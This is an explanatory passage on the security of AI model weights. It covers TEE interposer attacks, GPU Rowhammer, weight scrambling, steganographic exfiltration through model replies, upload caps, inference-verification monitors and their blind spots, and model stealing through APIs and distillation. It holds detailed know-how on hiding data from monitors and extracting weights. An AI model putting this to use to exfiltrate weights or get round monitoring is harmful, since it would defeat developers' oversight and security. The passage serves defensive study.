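### Attacks on the hardware

To save time, Intel and AMD encrypt main memory so that the result depends only on the encryption key, the memory address and the data. Writing the same value to the same address twice therefore produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer can't read the value but can tell when it recurs, and if a program is using a secret key, the pattern of repeats can reveal that key. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that used such patterns to extract model weights.

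In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and looks for repeats, while Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second. Like TEE.fail, WireTap monitors the traffic, but on the older DDR4 generation of memory. A fourth attack, in May 2026, needed no interposer.

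| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | An attestation key from SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, DDR4 memory | About $50 | Secrets held in protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys |
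| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan (2026) | Software only | No special hardware | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

The attestation keys are the most valuable of these, because a chip signs its reports with them. Anyone who extracts one can sign a report with any contents. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The attack took about 15 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the stolen keys also undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode, since an attacker can run AI workloads unprotected while making them appear protected.

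Such a forgery would pass the broker's checks in the key-release steps above, and the broker would send the decryption key to a machine whose operator can read everything. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still in the chip or held by an attacker. OPAQUE acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have solved it.

Intel and AMD say their TEEs aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. An update couldn't fix the cause. *TEE Anchor* explains that the fix requires a different memory encryption circuit in the processor. Intel once sold a consumer version of SGX that resisted these attacks by changing the encryption on every write, but discontinued it partly because it was slow.

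### Does the manufacturers' reply hold in a rented data centre?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) still protects weights from many attackers who lack physical access to the machine. A hacker who takes over the host's operating system from abroad can't insert a circuit board into it, and neither can another customer of the same cloud. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. Using a TEE there still stops many people who could otherwise copy the weights.

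The equipment for a physical attack on a TEE costs no more than the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker. The main obstacle is access to the server, which the cloud company's technicians have because they open servers and replace memory modules as part of their job. RAND gives criminal syndicates a high score for bribery, so they might recruit a technician, as might a foreign state. A developer who adopts TEEs to avoid trusting the cloud company therefore still has to trust the people who can open its machines. This is one argument for purpose-built secure data centres.

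The attack also doesn't have to happen in the data centre that the developer relies on. An attacker who has a copy of the encrypted weights and can contact the key broker could buy a server with an approved type of processor, extract its attestation key in private, and send the broker a forged report. If the broker accepts any genuine chip of that type, guards at the data centre can't stop it from releasing the decryption key to the attacker.

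To prevent this, the broker would have to accept only specific chips that the developer knows are in a specific building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about establishing which data centre runs a confidential machine, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their machines. If the broker accepts only those chips, an attacker has to extract the key from one of them, so the building's physical security matters again.

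The reply is weakest for models on a customer's own premises, the case for which OPAQUE wrote its manifest, because the customer can open the server without hurry. Attestation would still stop a careless customer, or an employee without access to the hardware. But a customer who has decided to steal the model would need only perhaps a thousand dollars more and some skilled work to get around it, and the theft could be worth millions.

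The 2026 attack uses only software, so the reply doesn't cover it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan server chips, introduced in 2021, and then read out the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret can make a vulnerable machine appear fully updated. Since a software update can't replace a secret built into the chip, a cautious developer would stop releasing keys to machines with these chips.

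### Changing the weights by hammering memory

An attacker may also damage the weights in an accelerator's memory without reading them. Memory cells store each bit as an electric charge. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows of cells, the disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows that the program has no permission to access. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computers since 2014.

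Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU in *GPUHammer* (2025). They produced eight bit flips, and a single well-placed flip reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from about 80 percent to below 1 percent.

One bit can do so much damage because a 16-bit fraction uses a few of its bits to set its scale and the others for its digits. Flipping the highest scale bit of a small weight multiplies it by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That weight then dominates every calculation it enters.

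A fingerprint check on the weights file would miss these bit flips, because they happen after the machine has loaded the file. The attacker must run a program on the same accelerator as the victim, so a developer that rents whole machines is largely safe from this attack. NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, this slows inference by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of the memory. The researchers found no flips on the A100, a data-centre accelerator with a different kind of memory. The experiment therefore shows a serious risk to shared workstation cards but is only weak evidence of danger to frontier models. A flip that ruins a model is also easy to notice, unlike a backdoor.

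### Scrambling the weights in software

Some researchers try to make the readable copy of the weights less useful to anyone who obtains it. CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues propose, rearranges the weights in an accelerator's memory. Serving software normally stores them in long unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them, so they are easy to reassemble from a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across memory in 2 MB blocks. It also sends meaningless traffic between the processor and the accelerator to slow down anyone copying data over that connection.

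The share of the address space with neighbouring blocks side by side in memory fell from 91 to 2 percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues then tried to rebuild models from copied memory. Without CloakLM they recovered 11 GB in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't put together even 64 MB in that time. A model of that size has only 32 blocks, but these can be in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

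different orders, and the simulated attacker tried one order after another until the model gave a known correct answer.

A more capable attacker might not have to guess the order of all the blocks at once, because CloakLM moves the blocks without altering the numbers in them. If the stolen model was adapted from a public one, its weights will resemble the public model's, and the attacker could match each block separately. Jain and colleagues don't report testing this. They also emulated the attack on the processor connection in software because the real attack needs custom hardware.

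CloakLM reports no slowdown from scrambling the memory once every 1,000 steps, although each scramble took between 1.5 and 3 seconds. That averages 1.5 to 3 milliseconds per step. If a step normally takes 20 milliseconds, scrambling would add 8 to 15 percent to that time, unless most of it happens while the model keeps working.

CloakLM relies on a trusted host. An intruder who controls the host's operating system can look up where each block went and undo the scrambling. TEEs are meant to keep this intruder out, while CloakLM is meant to stop someone who reads the accelerator's memory from outside. A TEE may leave the weights unencrypted in that memory, so the two could work together. On its own, CloakLM would not have stopped an attacker who used one of the serving-software flaws to run code on the machine.

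### Splitting the work between a TEE and an accelerator

Phones and other small devices often have a TEE on the processor but an unprotected accelerator. A split design puts disguised weights on the accelerator, while the TEE holds the information needed to correct the accelerator's results. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) does this for image-recognition networks.

MirageNet works because a weighted sum can be calculated in parts. Suppose the real weight is 7 and the input is 2. The developer splits the weight into 3 + 0.5 × 8 and gives the accelerator only the 3 and the 8. The accelerator returns 3 × 2 = 6 and 8 × 2 = 16. The trusted execution environment (TEE), which alone holds the 0.5, computes 6 + 0.5 × 16 = 14, the same as 7 × 2. MirageNet does this with whole grids of weights, shuffles their order and mixes in decoys. It also adds random numbers to the input before the accelerator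 receives it, and the TEE subtracts their effect afterwards.

Two earlier split designs failed to protect the weights. NNSplitter changed only 0.002 percent of them, on the theory that a thief wouldn't know which ones. But weights sorted by size normally form a smooth curve, and the altered ones stood out from it. A thief could then retrain just those weights to get nearly the original model. Soter disguised the weights with simple multiplications. Attackers undid these by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model from which the private one had been trained.

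Zheng and colleagues compare attacks by how accurate the thief's copy is, relative to a copy made only by asking the model questions. Unprotected weights gave a ratio of 2.6, and MirageNet's disguised weights gave 0.56. A thief could always get a ratio of 1 by ignoring the disguised weights and only asking questions, so the attack they tested made poor use of the available information. The result therefore doesn't show that MirageNet protects a model better than hiding the weights completely would. Zheng and colleagues accept that an adaptive attacker who asks many questions might still reach a ratio of 1.

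MirageNet runs at about 71 percent of the speed of an unprotected baseline, but the published speeds are for AlexNet, a 2012 image network that is tiny by current standards. The paper leaves the attention calculations of language models to future work, so the method cannot yet protect a chatbot. The paper also assumes a perfectly secure TEE, but on a phone or a customer's server, the possible thief owns the device and has the physical access that interposer attacks require.

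## Carrying weights out over the network, and how to limit it

Developers use encryption and trusted hardware to stop an intruder from reading the weights. These protections can fail, for instance if a flaw in the serving software lets the intruder run code next to the loaded model. The intruder then still has to move terabytes out of the data centre over a connection that normally carries replies to customers.

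A plain transfer of that size should stand out on a monitored network. An intruder who controls the server can instead hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies and collect them through accounts that look like ordinary customer accounts. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography, and it can be as simple as writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1.

### How long the theft would take

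Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a formula for the number of days such a theft takes:

T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

An attacker who hides a model's weights in the service's replies needs T = cM/(sEN) days to steal them. Here M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the developer has the same chance p of noticing the theft every day, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

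In one example, an attacker tries to steal the weights of a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights total 28.8 trillion bits (3.6 TB). The attacker has 200,000 accounts, and each receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A tenth of those bits can carry hidden data, and the daily chance of detection is 0.1 percent.

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion hidden bits per day

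28.8 trillion ÷ 4.8 billion = 6,000 days

0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2 percent chance of success

The model would be sixteen years old by the time the thief had copied the uncompressed weights. But if the thief first compresses them to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes 188 days and succeeds 83 percent of the time. It goes faster if the service also sends users images or audio. The table shows the formula's results for all four usage patterns that Brown and colleagues consider.

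| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Chance of success | Weights at 1/32 size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

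Adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold, which is more than the compression does. A fairly cheap protection is therefore to generate images and sound on separate machines and allow the servers that hold the language model to send only text. Brown and colleagues mention this only in an appendix.

The number of accounts matters just as much. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users and guess that an attacker could run 0.2 percent of the accounts without arousing suspicion. An attacker with 2,000 accounts would need 51 years to steal even the compressed weights through text.

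The detection rate is the weakest part of the model. It stays at 0.1 percent a day whether the attacker uses ten accounts or 200,000, so under the formula, using more accounts always improves the attacker's chances. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that heavier activity might be easier to detect. At 1 percent a day, the chance of stealing the compressed weights through text falls from 83 to 15 percent, but with images it is still 96 percent, because the theft takes only four days. The hidden share is also uncertain. The figure of one tenth comes from research on text, and Brown and colleagues apply it to images, sound and video only for simplicity.

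### How small a stolen model can get

A company that compresses a model to save money still has to run it quickly, but a thief can accept an unusable file as long as further training can repair it later.

Brown and colleagues divide the weights into small groups and replace each group with the closest match from a list of typical patterns, called a codebook. If the codebook has 256 patterns of 16 weights each, identifying the closest match takes 8 bits, so each weight takes up half a bit instead of 16, not counting the codebook itself. The method then encodes the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds an approximate set of weights and trains the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

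They tested the method on two small open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. They compared it with AQLM, whose compressed models must still run efficiently.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score | MMLU score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
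| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times with "minimal trade-offs". Their best evidence is the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits, a 14-fold reduction that they round up to 16. But it also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. On average, it gave the correct next token about two thirds of the probability that the original did. A multiple-choice exam with four options can miss that kind of damage.

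The larger model did much worse. At 2.26 bits it lost more than nine points, and at 1.5 bits it scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download for free. The comparison is a little unfair to the method because the larger model received only 50 million tokens of repair training, while the smaller one received a billion. A thief with more computing power could train it for longer. Until someone tests this, the results don't show that large models survive extreme compression better than small ones.

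The most alarming figure is a 160-fold reduction for Llama-3-70B, to 0.1 bits per parameter. It is based only on the average difference between the original and rebuilt weights. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run full evaluations on the Llama models. A low average error suggests that a thief might be able to use the rebuilt weights, but a few badly wrong weights can ruin a model, as a single flipped bit did in the Rowhammer experiment.

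Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size, as in the exfiltration example, leaves half a bit per parameter, slightly less than the smallest size that was tested on an exam. At 2 bits per parameter, where the evidence is better, stealing the weights through text takes 750 days and succeeds 47 percent of the time. The thief must also compress the weights on the compromised server, which takes computing time and memory that the developer might notice.

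### Capping what leaves the data centre

If only 10 GB leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, however they got in. Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping outgoing data close to real customer demand in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, February 2024). Counting bits is much simpler than judging whether each message contains stolen weights. The developer could split the signal from the outgoing cable and feed it to several independent counters, and could choose a cable too slow to carry the whole model quickly. Some of the other cables might be physically one-way.

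The cap protects the weights completely only if the replies a model sends over its lifetime add up to less data than its weights. Greenblatt argues that this is possible for a developer's best model. He assumes a training recipe that uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers' use then involved far more tokens than training did, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. Many of the tokens from customers' use would be prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre. Hidden reasoning and rejected drafts can stay inside too.

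As an example, he imagines that GPT-6 has 100 TB of weights and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If each token takes up 0.1 bits when it leaves,

8 billion × 100,000 × 0.1 ÷ 8 = 10 TB

which is a tenth of the weights.

Reaching 0.1 bits requires an inner and an outer data centre that both run a weaker model, whose loss the developer could tolerate. The strong model writes its reply in the inner centre. The weaker model predicts each token of that reply, and the inner centre sends only enough information to correct the predictions. The outer centre uses the same weaker model to reconstruct the reply, then sends it to the customer. A token takes about 0.01 bits to send if the weaker model gave it a probability of 99 percent, 1 bit at 50 percent, and 6.6 bits at 1 percent.

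In a small experiment that accompanied the proposal, replies were compressed to less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, later compressed replies from real chatbot conversations. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reduced them to 18 percent of their size, or to 10 percent (roughly 1.6 bits per token) with small add-ons trained for particular subjects. At that rate, Greenblatt's books would come to 160 TB, more than the weights. A weaker model trained specifically to imitate the strong one would probably compress the replies further.

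The numbers are less favourable for a service as busy as the one in the exfiltration example. Its 100 million users receive ten pages each, or about 7,000 tokens:

100 million × 7,000 × 1.6 ÷ 8 = 140 GB per day

Compressed to half a bit per parameter, the model takes up 112.5 GB, so a day's normal traffic could carry all of it. A cap on total traffic therefore can't rule out a theft. Also limiting each account to its usual share of that traffic would help more. The attacker's 200,000 accounts would then receive a total of 280 MB a day, and the theft would take at least 400 days even if their replies contained nothing but stolen data.

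Small leaks add up over many sessions. A comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* discusses a hypothetical leak of 128 bytes per session. At a billion sessions a month, it would carry out 0.64 TB in about five months.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says he isn't a security expert, gives as his personal guess a 25 percent chance that upload limits can cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance that they are at least a useful defence. He also points out that upload limits don't stop an intruder from running the model on the developer's own machines without taking the weights.

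Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with the release of Claude Opus 4. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed. The accompanying report describes these measures as protection against attackers who don't work for a state.

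### Sending only yes or no

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a much tighter limit. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model answers each question with one bit, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to be sent in, because the protected side can run an identical small model to generate the same ones. At ten bits per reply, stealing the 1.8-trillion-parameter model at half a bit per parameter would take 90 billion replies.

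The experiment used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the strong one. On problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus could solve, the method corrected between 7 and 72 percent of Haiku's answers, depending on the test, though the 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems.

Much of this improvement didn't come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own ten questions, it also corrected many of its mistakes.

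| Test | Corrected with Opus's answers | Corrected with Haiku's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Geometry | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 7.9% | 6.5% |

Opus could also see the correct solution while it answered the questions, which it couldn't with a real customer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues didn't test letters, advice or other tasks without a single right answer. For now, a customer who pays for the strong model would mostly get the weak one. Asking the strong model to rewrite its replies more briefly may be more practical. Together with compression, this shrank answers on competition mathematics problems to about 3 or 4 percent of their original size. Choosing the most compressible of several rewrites gave accuracy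 within a few percentage points of choosing one at random, but that comparison doesn't show whether the brief rewrites are as accurate as the full replies.

All these schemes work only if the sender and receiver get exactly the same result from the same model. The rounding differences that let outsiders identify serving software could make a compressed reply impossible to decode.

### Changing the weights themselves

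A developer can also alter the weights to make theft harder or to identify a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tried three such methods.

One defence is to train the model so that its weights compress badly. Compression with codebooks works well when groups of weights resemble each other, so the developer adds a penalty for similarity during training. After 100 million tokens of this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B was between 3 and 10 percent harder to compress. At best, this would extend a theft that takes 188 days to 206 days.

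Another is a moving-target defence, in which the developer keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. This is possible because the attention calculation depends on the product of the query weights and the key weights, and many different pairs give the same product. Suppose the two weights are 6 and 2 on Monday, and the developer changes them to 2 and 6 on Tuesday, so the product is 12 on both days. A thief who steals the first weight on Monday and the second on Tuesday gets 6 and 6, whose product is 36 instead of 12. In real models the weights are grids of numbers and the developer changes them with random rotations, but the idea is the same.

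The thief can undo this by working from the product, which the changes leave alone. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, breaks the product down into a consistent form, so pieces stolen on different days can be brought into line. Brown and colleagues inserted one such layer from the 1.5-billion-parameter model into a smaller model and got it working again within tens of training steps. Relearning all the layers at once was much harder, and they haven't rebuilt a whole model. A thief might also avoid the problem by saving one compressed copy on the server and sending out pieces of that.

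The third method, a forensic watermark, adds a hidden label to the weights that records when and where the developer deployed that copy. It spreads the 128-bit label over many randomly chosen weights in one layer, with extra bits for correcting errors. Each of these weights changes only slightly, in directions chosen to interfere as little as possible with the model's normal work. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and Brown and colleagues could still read all of it after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

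Brown and colleagues conclude that watermarking is the most attractive of the three because it is effective and cheap. It is cheap, but it helps only after a theft, and only if the developer gets hold of the stolen weights, which it wouldn't if a government ran the model in secret. The watermark test was also much milder than the theft described in the same paper, in which the thief compresses the weights drastically and then trains the model on a billion tokens. The test used no compression and about 1/800 as much training, and Brown and colleagues say they didn't deliberately try to remove the watermark.

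### Replaying the model's random choices

Upload limits restrict how much text leaves but don't check what it contains. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) is an early proposal to have another language model look for unusually improbable text. This catches weights sent as strings of numbers, but it can miss data that a thief hides by choosing between equally natural words.

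A stricter check uses the way language models pick words. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 60 percent, "dog" 30 percent and "fox" 10 percent. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "cat" if it is below 0.6, "dog" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "fox" otherwise. An intruder can ignore the random number and write "cat" to send a 0 and "dog" to send a 1, and the text will look normal.

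But computers generate these random numbers from a starting value, called a seed. Someone who knows the seed can reproduce the draw. If it was 0.72, the word should have been "dog", and "cat" is suspicious. If it was 0.6001, a tiny rounding difference could have tipped the choice either way, so the checker has to accept both words. An intruder can hide one bit there without standing out. (vLLM instead adds a random amount to each word's score and picks the highest, which a checker can reproduce just as well.)

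Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, build a monitoring system on this principle:

1. The public-facing server logs every prompt and reply, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged replies at random.
3. It runs the same model over each prompt and reply in a single prefill pass. This costs much less than writing the reply again, because the server can check all the tokens at once.
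4. A scoring method called Token-DiFR estimates how likely ordinary rounding noise would have been to produce each token with that seed.
5. The security team investigates users or machines whose replies contain too many unlikely tokens.

A companion paper, *DiFR* (2025), uses the same comparison to check whether a provider ran the promised model.

The system needs to check only a small fraction of replies if the theft lasts long enough. If 1 percent of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does.

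The main advantage of checking whether each token in a reply is acceptable, rather than using a filter, is that the check limits even an intruder who knows exactly how it works. If only one token is acceptable at a given position, the intruder can't hide anything there. Two acceptable tokens allow 1 bit, and eight allow 3. Adding these up gives the most that anyone could hide in the reply without triggering an alarm. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of tokens offer a real choice. If each of those allowed two options, an intruder could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 with a free choice of tokens.

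In practice the scores aren't that precise. About 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test. The system treats a token with a bad score as suspicious if it is among the model's top few candidates, and as dangerous if it is an unlikely candidate.

The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could hide less than 0.5 percent as much information in checked replies as in unchecked ones, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long.

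The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. For 500-token replies, the first rate would allow up to five false alarms per reply, and the second about one in every 20 replies. The higher rate would make it impractical for a developer to block replies automatically.

The paper also says that the method would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200, given "1000Gb of traffic per day". These figures are correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. If it means gigabits, the daily traffic is 125 GB, and the theft would take 8 days without the method and 1,600 with it.

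The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an intruder who fills every reply with stolen data, which even a crude filter should catch. The careful intruder in the exfiltration example hides much less. With verification, each account could receive at most

7,000 tokens × 16 bits × 0.005 = 560 hidden bits per day

instead of 24,000. This makes the theft about 43 times slower, so the 188 days become 22 years. That is still a large improvement, and it comes from a limit that doesn't depend on guessing the intruder's method. It applies only to text, however. If the same servers send out images, the intruder can hide the data there.

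### What verification takes for granted

The test prompts came from ordinary conversations, but a thief can choose prompts that leave the model with many nearly equal options. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much this would help. The tests also used ordinary token-by-token generation, whereas many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model speeds up generation by drafting several tokens for the large one to check. Some versions of speculative decoding would let a thief hide more data.

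The verification server must be trustworthy even though the intruder has already taken over the machines it monitors. It also holds another copy of the weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest running it in a trusted execution environment or disconnecting it almost entirely from the network. Disconnecting it is feasible because it serves no customers, and it could be limited to sending out its verdicts. The logs must be complete and impossible to alter without detection, and the intruder must not be able to predict which replies the server will check.

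The seeds also have to be trustworthy. The paper contradicts itself on this point, since its threat model lets outside attackers choose the seeds for their requests but an appendix assumes they can't. The appendix's assumption is the better one, because a thief who can try many seeds could keep the one whose honest reply happens to encode the next piece of data, and the verification server would not flag it. Developers who let customers set the seed would probably have to stop.

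Checking replies after they have gone out also can't stop a theft that takes minutes. The developer could hold each reply until it passes the check, but would then have to check every reply and make customers wait.

An intruder can also send data out through the timing of messages, unless the service sends them at a steady pace. The intruder may not need the model's replies at all, because engineers' computers and training clusters often have their own outside connections, and a stolen password may be enough to copy a checkpoint to an outside storage account.

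Encrypted backups are a particular problem for any defence that relies on the weights being large. A thief who has already copied a backup from a poorly guarded storage system needs to steal only the key, which is typically 256 bits long. Even if verification held the thief to 0.5 percent of the usual capacity, or 0.08 bits per token, the key would fit into 3,200 tokens, about five pages of text.

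## Copying a model through its public interface

A customer with an account can start copying a model without breaking into a data centre. They can try to recover the model's parameters or imitate its behaviour.

Someone who recovered all of a model's parameters would have the original model, just as if they had stolen the file. Imitation produces a model with different weights that gives similar answers. The imitator needs a reasonably good model to start from and hardware to train it on, and the copy may do badly on subjects the imitator never asked about. Imitation is still far more useful in practice, because published attacks on commercial language models have recovered only a small part of their parameters.

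### Recovering the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, took advantage of the way a language model chooses its next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scores come from a single multiplication:

scores = W × g

Here g is the hidden vector, a list of h numbers that the model computes from the prompt, and h is the model's width. W is a grid with one row for each token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Since W is the same for every prompt, the lists of scores can differ from each other in only h independent ways.

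Suppose a model has five tokens and h = 2.

| Token | Row of W | Scores for prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 3, g = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The customer sees only the scores. In every row, the third score is twice the first plus the second. A fourth prompt's scores would also be a mixture of the first two columns, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The table's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, so the customer has learned that h is 2 without seeing W or g.

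The first two columns also reveal W up to a linear transformation. They equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 grid made of the two hidden vectors, which the customer doesn't know. The customer can't work out that grid even with more prompts, because different values of W and the hidden vectors can produce the same scores. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged.

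Commercial services did not show customers the full list of scores. But OpenAI's interface reported the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their scores. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to bring other tokens into the top five, then subtracted it to work out the original scores. OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths.

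| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They recovered W only for ada and babbage, and did not attempt it on the other three models, to protect their weights.

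W is only the last layer, a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million numbers, or 0.4 percent of the total. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. They also saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because the steps between layers are nonlinear. When a developer keeps a model's size secret, however, the width gives some indication of it.

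OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. One suggested measure, refusing requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias would prevent the attack, but programmers use it to keep a model's output to a required format. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of this use.

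Later research has refined the attack but hasn't made it a way to copy models. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that hidden vectors lie on a sphere after the model's final normalisation step, which narrows the unknown transformation of W to a rotation or reflection. The paper also examines one layer deeper, where the scores can reveal how many dimensions the model actually uses, though this doesn't give the copier that layer's weights.

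### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, the copier trains a "student" model to give a higher probability to the words in a "teacher" model's answers, without trying to recover the teacher's parameters. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

A student model can learn from the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. The reasoning is the text the teacher writes while working towards an answer, and it shows how to break a problem down and correct mistakes. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and these grades serve as the reward signal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

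A researcher can measure what a student gains from the copied model by testing it before and after training. To measure what the reasoning adds, the researcher needs to train two copies of the same student, one on the output customers normally see and the other on that output plus the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study that used this design to measure skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that distillation significantly improved students in the company's own research, with fewer exchanges than its rivals had collected, but gives no test scores.

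Both companies also warn that the student model can gain dangerous skills without gaining the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since general programming skill helps with attacks as well as defence. The argument is also convenient for companies that want governments to act against their competitors.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access.

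The September report accused seven companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Accounts alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
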